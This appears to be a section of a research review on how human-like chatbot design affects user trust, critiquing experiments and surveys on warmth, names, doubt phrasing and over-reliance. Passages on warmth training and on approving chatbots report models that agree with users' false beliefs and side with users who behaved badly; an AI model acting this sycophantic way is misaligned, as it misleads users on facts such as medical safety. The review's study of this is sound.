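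### Conversations in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran the most informative test so far of human-like design in chatbots, because they let 3,500 people hold real conversations with GPT-4o in their own languages. Participants in the experiments above could not ask their own questions.

In their first study, which had no experimental comparison, 1,100 people in ten countries described what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Although designers put so much effort into warmth, it came up in fewer than 0.5% of answers, as rarely as consciousness.

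The percentages are approximate. Two researchers sorted 100 of the answers under 38 labels and agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), partly because many labels were rare. A language model then sorted the full set. Still, sorting errors are unlikely to explain why so many more people mentioned the flow of the conversation than consciousness.

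Ratings of how human the chatbot seemed varied widely by country, averaging 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. About 76% of all participants said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just used. That preference gives companies a commercial reason to make chatbots more human-like, regardless of the effect on trust.

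For the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues built two bundles of features from what users had mentioned and varied them independently. The first was surface design, such as the emoji, the name and the uneven replies, and its machine-like alternative was a robot emoji with steady, neutral replies. The second was sociability, and its alternative was a factual manner that kept to the task.

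The chatbot had four versions, and about 600 people used each one. The participants included 400 people each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. All of them knew they were talking to a language model.

Human-like surface design alone raised the chatbot's "humanlike" rating by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised it by 0.18. The version with both raised it by 0.39 (b = 0.386), about the sum of the two effects. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not change significantly.

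In the trust game after the chat, people sent almost identical amounts to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen limit. They set the limit at d = 0.20, and the data ruled out larger differences in either direction.

The sample size implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.12. This is about a third as wide as Heyselaar's interval for the politeness effect, so it is much better evidence of a near-zero effect. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

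The human-like design made people send more messages (d = 0.25), in chats that lasted only four or five minutes. The chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, so people may have sent more messages partly because they were replying to a more talkative partner. A company that measured success by the number of messages would have reason to choose the human-like version, but it could not conclude from this that its customers trusted the chatbot more.

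Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people did not change their minds about how competent the chatbot was or whether it shared their goals. The ratings fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by varying the chatbot's competence.

### Brazil and Japan

The overall result could hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, the human-like design made people say they trusted the AI more, and made them more willing to use it again and more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, people who used the version with human-like surface design but low sociability said they trusted it less, and were less inclined to use it again or see it as a friend.

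Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines and so quicker to notice when one seems fake. Or the name and uneven typing speed might have seemed odd rather than human in Japan, where the "humanlike" rating did not rise significantly.

Both explanations may be premature. The country analysis compared three versions with the least human-like one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these 108 comparisons would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect. Each version also had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.40 but not a small effect. The trust findings for Brazil and Japan are based on self-reported trust rather than the number of points people sent.

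Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about particular countries. In their abstract, however, they make the stronger claim that the effects of human-like design are "culturally contingent". A new experiment in Brazil and Japan, with several hundred people per chatbot version, could settle the question fairly cheaply.

### Limits of a chat about food

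The conversations were about harmless everyday topics, such as favourite foods, so participants had little reason to wonder whether they could trust the chatbot. The man asking about warfarin and ibuprofen has much more at stake, and dual-process accounts allow for either a weaker or a stronger effect in his case.

The trust game mainly measured trust in the AI's goodwill, and its blunt warning that the AI would try to maximise its own points could have outweighed any goodwill from four minutes of friendly chat. The equivalence test shows that human-like design hardly changed behaviour in this game, but that result may not apply to whether people believe medical advice.

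The versions also differed only modestly. All four used GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so even the least human-like version was fluent and polite. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that voices might have stronger effects than text, and that a single session can't show what happens over months.

The researchers write that human-like design did not produce the feared over-trust in ordinary conversations, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They didn't measure whether the chatbot's answers were right, so they can't tell whether anyone trusted it too much. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells conversational AI, and the fourth did the work while at Google Research. They state that Google had no part in the design or analysis, and they have published the data. They had planned to register their analysis in advance, but they never formally filed the plan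 for the second study because of an upload problem.

### A financial adviser named David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, used the eight-version design that could have separated the effects of Iris's features. They had 1,256 people, more than 90% of them in the United States, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or "bot#156", and wrote either in a friendly style with small talk or in a distant, procedural one. Participants then rated how human it seemed on a seven-point scale.

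| Change to the adviser | Rise in perceived human-likeness | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly instead of procedural style | 0.29 points | 0.18 |
| Photo of a person instead of a computer | 0.20 points | 0.13 |
| "David" instead of "bot#156" | 0.01 points | 0.005 |

The name alone had no effect. If that holds for other chatbots, calling the system Maya would matter less than having it greet people and speak kindly. The effect of the photo was on the borderline of significance, and the friendly style made only a small difference. Differences between the eight versions accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed to participants. The rest came from differences between the participants and from chance.

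Reani and colleagues measured trust in the adviser's competence ("cognitive trust") separately from trust based on warmth and goodwill ("affective trust"). None of the three cues had a significant effect on either, alone or in combination. This agrees with the ten-country study, even though the topic was one where mistakes are expensive. But participants only imagined investing their savings, so the stakes were hypothetical, though higher than in a chat about food.

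### Why an indirect effect is weak evidence

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-like design makes advice seem less risky by increasing trust. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. In their model, cues make the adviser seem human, which raises trust, and trust in competence lowers perceived risk. People who rated the adviser as more human did trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

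The problem is the middle step, how human the adviser seemed. The researchers randomly assigned people to David or bot#156, but they couldn't randomise how human each person found the adviser. Suppose Ruth and Tom both use the same version. Ruth likes new technology and rates generously, so she scores the adviser highly for both human-likeness and trust. Tom dislikes chatbots and gives it low scores for both. With enough people like Ruth and Tom, the two ratings will be correlated even if seeming human has no effect on trust.

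Randomisation doesn't solve this, because it spreads people like Ruth and Tom evenly across the eight versions but not across high and low ratings of human-likeness. Trust could also influence how human the adviser seems. If a recommendation impressed Ruth, she might trust the adviser more and therefore find it more human. Participants rated both things in the same questionnaire after the chat, so we can't tell from the timing which came first.

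Reani and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the same screen affects people differently, so perceived human-likeness measures the dose of human-likeness each person received. But unlike the dose in a drug trial, which the doctor chooses, this one is set by the participants' own ratings and anything else that influences how they rate things.

In their data, people who found the adviser more human thought the investment slightly riskier overall (r = 0.10), which fits poorly with the conclusion. The reduction in perceived risk appears only when the model separates out the path through cognitive trust. Affective trust did not lower perceived risk in the model, contrary to the claim in the abstract that both kinds of trust do.

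It would be a mistake, however, to treat the lack of a direct effect as proof that the indirect path doesn't exist. The cues changed perceived human-likeness so little that any effect on trust would have been tiny. The reported correlation and standard deviations imply that each extra point of human-likeness went with this many extra points of affective trust:

0.59 × 1.15 / 1.64 ≈ 0.41

The friendly style raised human-likeness by 0.29 points. If the correlation between human-likeness and affective trust were entirely causal, this would have raised affective trust by 0.29 × 0.41 ≈ 0.12 points, or about d = 0.10. An experiment with 628 people in each group would detect an effect of that size a little less than half the time. The experiment therefore makes a large effect of these cues unlikely, but it can't distinguish a small indirect effect from no effect.

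Several other studies have the same weakness. In Cohn and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people who found the system more human also found it more trustworthy, although neither speech nor the use of "I" changed overall trustworthiness. Waytz and colleagues reported that perceived human-likeness explained people's trust in Iris, but their questions about human-likeness asked how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route, which is close to asking whether it was a good driver. They also coded the ordinary car as 0, the self-driving car as 1 and Iris as 2, which mixed the effect of automation with that of the human-like cues.

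A better test would greatly vary how human a chatbot seems, keep its answers the same, and measure whether trust changes. The ten-country study came closest to this, and trust did not change, at least as measured by the game.

### Showing what an assistant can do

If human-like cues don't change trust because they don't affect perceived competence, cues about competence might work better. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested this with 270 American Reddit users, who saw an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant either only summarised the post or also tagged its topic and checked its facts. In some versions, it also briefly explained why it had produced its output.

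People who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent, more human or more trustworthy. The explanations appeared to improve one kind of trust, the belief that the assistant had users' interests at heart (p = 0.021), but this effect was no longer significant after Mao and colleagues corrected for testing 12 effects at once.

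The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed small ones. Participants also judged the assistant from a panel of prepared text, without asking it anything. People who use an assistant for a month see how well it performs, which may affect their trust far more than a list of its functions.

Mao and colleagues also looked at how the ratings were related, but cautioned that these relationships don't show cause and effect. Among people who found the assistant equally intelligent, those who found it more human were more likely to think it had their interests at heart, but not significantly more likely to think it was honest or able. Perceived intelligence was related to all three, most closely to ability.

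If that pattern reflects a real effect, a human manner would increase trust in a chatbot's goodwill more than trust in its answers. In the driving study, Waytz and colleagues argued instead that a machine that seems to have a mind should seem more competent. The ten-country study fits the newer pattern in part, since its human-like design did not raise ratings of competence. But the design also didn't make people send the chatbot more points, so the study does not support the idea that trust in its goodwill rises instead.

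### Warmth, personality and conversational style

Unlike some other experiments, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's manner was related to how much people trusted it. The study analysed more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (the ability to understand what someone is thinking) predicted both trust and how human the chatbots seemed. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness.

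This finding weighs against the null results and shows that a chatbot can gain trust without seeming more human. However, warmth also predicted everything else that Kadambi and colleagues measured, including how useful, how frustrating and how similar to themselves people found the chatbot. Warmth may have improved people's general opinion of the chatbot, including their trust in it. General approval shows up more easily in ratings than in a game with money, which could be one reason the ten-country study found no effect on transfers.

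Differences in personality seem to matter less for trust than for other judgements. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compares eight chatbot personalities, which differed in attitude, authority and reasoning style, in conversations about a charitable cause. People's ratings of competence differed across the eight, but their ratings of trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.06). A result this close to the threshold does not show that personality has no effect on trust, and people did trust pessimistic chatbots slightly less than optimistic ones, by 0.22 points. Even that difference would be an effect of tone rather than human-likeness, because an optimistic chatbot is no more human-like than a pessimistic one.

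In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people choose a chatbot's personality using sliders for eight traits and had them talk to it about stress, a nightmare and a difficult team project. Average trust rose from 3.57 before the session to 3.85 afterwards, and the researchers suggest that using the system caused the increase.

But the first score measured trust in automated agents in general, and the second measured trust in this particular chatbot. Someone who has just had three helpful conversations with a chatbot might well trust it more than automated agents in general, even without the sliders. The study had no comparison group that used the same chatbot with a fixed personality, so it can't show whether the sliders affected trust.

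In the conversation about stress, 38% of participants ended with the sliders low on most traits but high on helpfulness, a profile that Jayasiriwardene and colleagues labelled "Calm Reliable Assistant". Many others preferred a livelier and more engaging partner, so a single friendly default will not suit everyone, even for the same task.

Customer-service researchers have studied a related cue, conversational human voice, which is a style of writing that makes an organisation sound like a person. Liebrecht and Van der Weegen (2019) tested it in an experiment with 125 people in *Menselijke chatbots* ("Humanlike chatbots"). The near-replication in *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* confirmed that this style increases social presence, but found that it did not significantly change how warm or competent the chatbot seemed overall.

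The replication also reports that greater social presence led to a better attitude towards the brand. This claim has the same weakness as David's indirect effect, because participants were not randomly assigned to feel more or less social presence. Neither study included trust among its main outcomes.

People rarely mention a chatbot's manner when they explain their own decisions. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on using chatbots to search for information, seven participants mentioned warmth, while 50 said that they trusted (19) or distrusted (31) chatbots by default. Three of the seven counted warmth in the chatbot's favour and four counted it against. One of the four complained that the chatbot "was frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". People often don't know what has influenced them, so warmth may also have affected participants who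 didn't mention it.

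## Experiments in which the system gives wrong answers

The chats about favourite foods had no right or wrong answers, so they couldn't reveal over-trust. In other experiments, researchers had the system give wrong answers and tested whether a friendly manner made people accept more of them.

### A health assistant that gave only false answers

Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a set of samples, received false information in reply, and rated how credible it was. The researchers varied how conversational the replies were. Separately, they gave each person one of four arrangements for checking the answer:

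- no means of checking
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people could click to see whether evidence supported the answer
- a button that they had to click before going on.

People who received the more conversational replies found the information more credible, even when the claims were absurd. One such claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

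Every answer was false, so none of the extra credibility was deserved, which makes this experiment better evidence of over-trust than any in the previous sections. But a claim can become more credible without anyone believing it, for instance if people go from finding it ridiculous to finding it doubtful. The effect may also have been small, since with about 240 people per style, a difference of only d = 0.18 could be significant. Because the assistant was never right, the experiment can't show whether the style made people worse at telling true answers from false ones. It might have made true answers more credible too.

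Liao and Sundar explain the effect by saying that the conversational style weakened people's belief that machines can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions (the unfavourable machine heuristic). If so, people had a poor reason to believe a claim about chemotherapy, whose truth doesn't depend on detecting emotions. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers didn't randomise people's beliefs about machines.

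The warning icon did not reduce trust on its own. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check. Where clicking was optional, nearly half clicked, or fewer than 60 people if the four groups were about equal in size. They may have clicked because they already doubted the answer, and if so, their trust would have been lower whatever the button showed them. The compulsory button avoids this problem if researchers compare everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button, because any fall in trust would then come from the checking.

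### When half the answers are right

*The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones. Its tone was neutral for some participants. For the rest, it opened with "Amazing question!" and gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words. All participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

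People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's (p = 0.03). Warmth about doubled the odds of agreeing (estimated coefficient 0.72; e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). For example, someone who would agree with half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would agree with about two thirds of the warm one's.

The researchers conclude that warmth leads to over-reliance by increasing agreement when the chatbot is wrong. However, the estimated effect on agreement when the chatbot was right was almost the same, at 0.66, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The more natural reading is that warmth made people somewhat readier to accept any answer, as in the imaginary example of the plain and friendly chatbots. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right overall.

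It also didn't significantly reduce accuracy on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. The rise in agreement didn't have to lower accuracy, because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Trust in chatbots for finding information had a clearer effect. People who trusted them more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out across all six questions. The researchers measured this trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it.

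### Who checks, and what they check

In the same experiment, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites to check the answer to every question, and 63 did so for none. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answer had a significant effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources.

Checking ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate, though consulting other AI tools did. This may be because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results were misleading. By contrast, someone who looks up warfarin and ibuprofen would easily find the warning against taking them together.

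People also overstate how much they check. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants received medical answers with links to sources. They said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

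Citations can lead people to trust a chatbot more than they should, even if they never open the sources and the chatbot seems no more human. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer.

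### After a mistake

Human-like design might also affect how much people trust a system after it makes an error. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people were more forgiving of a chatbot's errors when it was highly human-like. Forgiveness is useful if errors are rare, but it prolongs over-trust if the system is often wrong. Human-like design could also make people less forgiving, because a system that seems like a competent person may raise expectations and so disappoint people more when it fails. The harsher judgement of human-looking male robots in the simulated shop hints at this.

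Both possibilities assume that the user notices the mistake. In the six-question experiment, people who first got a wrong answer from the chatbot were about as likely to agree with it later as people who first got a right one. Many of them probably never discovered the error, so this result isn't evidence that they forgave it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports that trust typically declines once people check references and find them inaccurate. The man with the sore back may not learn that Maya was wrong until a pharmacist tells him or he starts to bleed.

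### Training a model to be warm

In the experiments so far, the chatbot gave the same wrong answers whatever its manner. But a company may make its chatbot friendlier by retraining the model behind it, which can change the answers as well as the tone. Friendly design can then both make users less critical of mistakes and cause more of them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the second of these on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama. They rewrote chatbots' replies in real conversations with people to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained each model further on the rewritten conversations. They then compared the warm models with the originals on questions with known answers.

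| Subject of the questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the researchers' example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, reports that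 most models will say coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response".

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. A company that relied on those tests could miss the problem. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in error rates.

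*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports a test in which the researchers instructed two of the models to be warm instead of retraining them. Error rates rose less than with retraining, and less consistently, though one model's rose by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

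This probably happens because people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to be warm also becomes somewhat less likely to contradict people. If so, developers could avoid the trade-off by also training warm models to disagree when they should. The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

The two kinds of harm can combine. Suppose a plain chatbot gets 20 of 100 medical questions wrong and its users accept half of the mistakes, leaving them with 10 false beliefs. If a warm manner makes them accept two thirds of the mistakes, as the estimate from the six-question experiment suggests, they end up with about 13. If warmth training instead raises the number of mistakes to about 29 and users still accept half, they end up with about 14. With both effects, they end up with about 19, nearly twice the original number. These figures are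 only an illustration because they combine two unrelated experiments, but they show why testing a friendly manner on fixed answers could understate the harm.

### Models that take the user's side

Warm models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs is a form of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The flattery experiments of the 1990s showed that people like a computer that praises them. Cheng and colleagues studied the more consequential question of whether people trust an AI that approves of what they have done.

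They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the poster had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In three experiments, 2,405 people then received either approval or disapproval from an AI. Two of the experiments used imagined conflicts from the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who received approval became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more, both in its ability and reliability and in its morality and integrity, by roughly half a point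 on a scale from 0 to 7.

One of these experiments also varied human-like style separately from approval. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the tone of a close friend while keeping its content. The friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or whether they would make amends, and it had no overall effect on trust. The only sign of an effect was a barely significant interaction between tone and approval on moral trust (−0.57). An earlier version by Cheng and colleagues gives the same estimate for a different outcome, people's willingness to use the AI again, so the interaction is weak evidence that tone matters.

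Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral AI for comparison, so they can't say whether people trusted the approving one more than usual or the disapproving one less. People may simply resent a machine that tells them they were wrong. A quarrel between friends also has no certain right answer. The forum's verdict is a reasonable standard for the imagined conflicts, but nothing similar exists for the real ones, where each participant described only one side.

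In another experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written every reply. Participants trusted the supposed person more, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for morality, but approval from either source influenced them about equally. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may therefore lower their trust without reducing the influence of flattery.

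### "I'm not sure, but..."

Some human-like wording makes people more careful. For example, a chatbot can say, as a person might, that it doesn't know whether two medicines are safe together.

Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw answers with no expressions of doubt, and a fourth had to find the answers themselves, without AI.

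The AI's wrong answers misled many people. When it was wrong and expressed no doubt, people using it answered correctly 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without it. When it was right, it raised accuracy from 78% to 89%.

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's agreement with it fell from 81% to 75%, and their share of correct answers rose from 64% to 73%. They also became less willing to use the system, although they didn't rate it as less trustworthy or more human. People still relied on the AI too much, and those without it did best on the questions it got wrong.

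Kim and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". Only the first-person version differed significantly from no expression of doubt, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, people agreed with doubtful answers less often than with confident ones, and the drop was larger for the impersonal wording (from 85% to 71%) than for the first-person wording (from 80% to 73%).

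The researchers had also placed the doubts at random, so an answer with "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than one without it. This helped because the AI was wrong half the time, and with a better system it could do harm. Within the first-person group, doubt raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%) and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%). If those estimates held for a system that is right a fraction p of the time, the benefits and costs would balance when

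8.4 × (1 − p) = 3.0 × p, which gives p ≈ 0.74

Above about 74% accuracy, doubts expressed at random would lose more right answers than they gained. The estimates are rough, but they explain why a chatbot needs to express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

People rely more on answers that are worded confidently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All three use "I", so the same human-like cue can accompany almost no reliance or almost complete reliance, depending on the confidence expressed. Chatbots usually err towards confidence. In their paper on measuring over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues note that people hear plain statements as confident, and that the human raters whose judgements shape these models often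 prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

Showing uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares several ways of showing it. Marking individual words or word fragments as uncertain made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at spotting errors. Marking relations within the answer as uncertain led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's own account of where it might be wrong. Microsoft's design examples for AI products include first-person doubt, but the company warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

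### Why the ten-country experiment found no effect on trust

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero effect on trust in the ten-country experiment, probably in part because the studies measured different things. The trust game mainly concerned the chatbot's goodwill, while Liao and Sundar asked whether a particular piece of information was credible. Cohn and colleagues similarly found that speech affected ratings of individual answers but not overall trust.

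The cues also differed in kind and strength. In the six-question experiment, people rated the warm chatbot 0.88 points warmer than the neutral one on a seven-point scale (about d = 0.8), whereas David's friendly style barely changed how human the financial adviser seemed. The scales differ, but a cue that people hardly notice is unlikely to change what they believe. Approval and expressions of doubt, which change the content of the system's answers, had clearer effects than a friendly tone. Cheng and colleagues also found little effect when they changed only the tone.

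Higher stakes are a less convincing explanation. The topics were more serious than favourite foods, but the participants had little to lose. No one in Liao and Sundar's experiment had to choose between ginger and chemotherapy, and people in the six-question experiment could earn about ten pence a question. To find out whether stakes matter, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answers in the same two styles and vary how much they could lose by making a mistake.

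## Surveys and studies of everyday use

The participants in those experiments spent a few minutes with a system that a researcher had chosen. Surveys can cover systems that people already use at home, and they cost little to run, so many studies of human-likeness and trust use them.

In a typical survey, a few hundred people rate how human a system seems, how much they enjoy it and how much they trust it. The researchers then fit a structural equation model, a diagram in which arrows join the ratings in an order based on a theory, such as from human-likeness to enjoyment to trust. Software calculates the strength of each link from the correlations between ratings. It can show that a diagram fits the data badly, but the data will often fit just as well with an arrow reversed, so the direction of the arrows comes from the theory rather than the answers.

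Reports of these surveys often describe their findings in causal terms. *Assessing How the "Humanness" of Smart Voice Assistants (SVAs) Drives Consumer Satisfaction* (2025), based on data from 449 people, concludes that anthropomorphism and two other factors "significantly enhance" users' sense of control. A survey like this can establish only that people who report higher levels of these factors also report a greater sense of control.

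### Enjoyment and security risk

In October 2026, KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* announced a University of Kansas study, "Sounds Good and Feels Better", published in *Information & Management*. Andrew Chen and his team analysed survey answers from 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more human-like tended to enjoy it more. Those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was linked to perceived risk only indirectly, through enjoyment.

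Chen's explanation is that users can't inspect the technology behind a voice assistant, so they judge it by how comfortable they feel. That may well be right, but the team didn't change the design of any assistant, so the influence could also run the other way. People who don't mind having a microphone in the kitchen may enjoy the device more for that reason. People who strongly object to the microphone have probably stopped using the device, so a survey of users would miss them.

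Perceived security risk is also only one part of trust. It concerns what might happen to a user's recordings and personal data. The man on warfarin needs to know whether the answer about ibuprofen is right, and he could be careful about that even if he is relaxed about his data.

### Why the ratings rise together

As with Ruth and Tom, the imaginary users of the financial adviser, the two ratings can rise together simply because some people like a chatbot more than others do. Suppose that liking a chatbot correlates at 0.8 with rating it as human and also at 0.8 with trusting it. Even if human-likeness and trust have no effect on each other, the two ratings will correlate at

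0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

This is slightly higher than the correlation of 0.59 that Reani and colleagues found between human-likeness and trust in their financial adviser's goodwill. Asking all the questions in one questionnaire can raise the correlation further, because some people try to answer consistently.

*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these problems. The study showed 306 people TransLingo, a tool that appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back, and participants compared the final English with the original. TransLingo had no face, voice, conversation or other obvious human-like cues, yet anthropomorphism predicted trust, as it usually does. Its standardised coefficient was 0.67, more than twice that for perceived intelligence (0.29).

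The wording of the questions explains much of this link. To measure anthropomorphism, Mao and colleagues adapted the questions that Waytz and colleagues had asked about the car named Iris, including how smart the system seemed and how well it understood the context. The trust questions were about how accurate its translations were. Anyone who thought the translations were good would give high ratings on both sets of questions. An index of overlap between the two sets was 0.87. Values near 1 mean that they can hardly be told apart, and researchers usually want a value below 0.85 or 0.90. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that using a single questionnaire may have contributed to the link.

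They also varied the quality of the output. Some participants saw versions that a language model had simplified, and others saw versions in which a researcher had restored much of the lost content. With simple stories, the restored versions raised the tool's scores for anthropomorphism from 5.77 to 6.82 out of 10 (about d = 0.5) and for trust from 6.70 to 7.43 (about d = 0.4). Better output seems to have made the tool appear more human and more trustworthy, although its manner didn't change. The researchers tested the two versions in different periods between 2023 and 2025, so attitudes to AI may have shifted. But a general shift should also have raised the scores for more difficult texts, and those scores didn't rise.

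Those difficult texts, from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, are a small example of trust that doesn't depend on quality. Of all the content words in either the original or the restored version, 45% appeared in both, compared with only 14% for the simplified version. Participants had the original in front of them, yet they trusted the tool about equally in both cases (6.57 and 6.73), presumably because the original was too hard to compare with the output.

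### Surveys that include a comparison

A few surveys also compare designs, which shows how much a cue contributes relative to other factors. Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, asked 180 people about 14 personal characteristics, from age to their attitude towards chatbots designed for companionship. Together these explained about 75% of the variation in people's intention to use such a chatbot, and experience and attitude mattered most. The figure is high partly because asking people whether using a chatbot is a good idea is close to asking whether they intend to use one.

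The same people then rated chatbots with more and less human-like pictures and names, and were slightly more willing to use the more human-like ones. Because each person saw both kinds, this is evidence that the cues themselves made the difference, though in willingness to use a chatbot rather than in trust. Rüth and colleagues conclude that other things seem to matter more.

*Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (Charles, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) found that teenagers trusted a conversational chatbot about as much as one with menus. In the study, 224 Australian school students, with an average age of 16.8, tried two chatbots that direct young people to help with problems such as cyberbullying. One offered menus and the other let students type in their own words. About as many students were willing to click on the recommended support links with the menus (142) as with the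 conversation (141).

The conversational version was not very human-like, because it chose from prewritten replies and apologised when it didn't understand. The developers used prewritten replies to avoid unsuitable answers on sensitive subjects. The study is therefore weak evidence of how teenagers would respond to a fluent language model, but it does suggest that a school could offer a predictable menu without losing their trust.

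With either chatbot, students who clicked its links trusted it more than those who didn't, by roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. Part of this difference comes from how trust was measured, since the trust questions included whether the recommendations were relevant, and students naturally click on links that seem relevant to them.

### Older adults and companions that "pretend to be human"

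Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'* describes a study of 140 people in Singapore aged 60 to 89. Each talked with Ami Chat, a chatbot that speaks in short, colloquial phrases and appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. They were more willing to use it in daily life if it seemed genuine, if talking with it felt like talking with a friend, and if they felt confident operating it. After the researchers accounted for how close the conversation felt, people who found Ami Chat more human-like were less willing to use it.

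Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports the last result without the condition about closeness. The headline also implies that participants chose between a more and a less human-like design, but they all used the same chatbot, which had a human-like cartoon.

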